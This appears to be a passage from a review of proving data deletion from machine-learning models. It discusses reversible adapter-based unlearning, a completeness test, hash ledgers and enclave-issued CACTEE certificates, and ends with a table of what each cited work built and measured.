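Reversibility is an odd goal for a right to erasure, because someone has to keep whatever is needed to restore the removed knowledge. The example uses FUSED, which freezes the original model and trains small adapters to overwrite what it learned from the deleted records. Anyone who holds the model could presumably remove the adapters and recover the original. A patient who withdrew consent probably wouldn't want that to be possible, though a hospital might.

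The suggested test for completeness checks whether performance on the deleted data drops by more than, for example, 90%. An honest deletion of ordinary records would usually fail this test, because a cancer model retrained without the deleted scans could still read most of them correctly.

A more useful suggestion is a shared ledger where the hospitals record hashes of every request, update and check. The ledger would give all participants the same dated history, which Eisenhofer and colleagues assume they already have, but it wouldn't show that anyone computed an update correctly. VERIFUL's hospital case is hypothetical, though, and its ratings of the methods are judgements rather than measurements.

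### Certificates that outsiders can check later

An ordinary attestation gives proof to whoever is connected to the machine at the time, but an auditor may arrive months later. In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) built a system that issues lasting certificates. Its controller, an SGX enclave, creates a signing key when it starts and includes a hash of the matching public key in its attestation. It then sets up a protected virtual machine, with a confidential GPU and no network access, to run a public program on private data. The enclave signs hashes of the program, the inputs and the outputs. Anyone who receives the certificate can check the attestation and the signature, even after the enclave has shut down.

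Akkus and Rimac released the code and tested it on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an NVIDIA H100. They produced 12 certificates for datasets, models and software, each taking between two and a half minutes and three hours. Certifying a 135-million-parameter language model's benchmark score took 65 minutes. Eleven of the 12 certificates were 130 KB or smaller.

None of the 12 was for a training run or a deletion, but the system could probably be adapted. The public program would be the deletion procedure. Each certificate can include the certificates of its inputs, so an auditor could trace a model back through earlier deletions. The program would also have to carry the list of deleted records from one run to the next, so that the provider couldn't add those records back.

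The certificates also contain evidence of where the computation took place, such as the cloud company's records and the time signals take to reach machines in known locations. Akkus and Rimac aim to identify only the country, which wouldn't tell a user whether the machine was in an independent data centre or in the provider's own building. They treat physical attacks as out of scope and leave for future work the question of which legal requirements a certificate could satisfy.

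### Has anyone put this into service?

Companies already use attested hardware in live products. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, for example, uses it to protect messages while an AI model processes them. Research on deletion proofs is at a much earlier stage.

| Work | Built and measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Training and deletion for one SISA shard in SGX | A service that combines several shards |
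| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Proofs of training and deletion for very small models | Proofs for models of practical size |
| Wang and colleagues | Proofs of single training steps with masked records | A proof of a full retraining run |
| Akkus and Rimac | 12 certificates on a commercial cloud | Certificates for training or deletion |
| *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* | Nothing | The whole framework |

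None of these works describes a live service that proves deletions to its users, with either trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.
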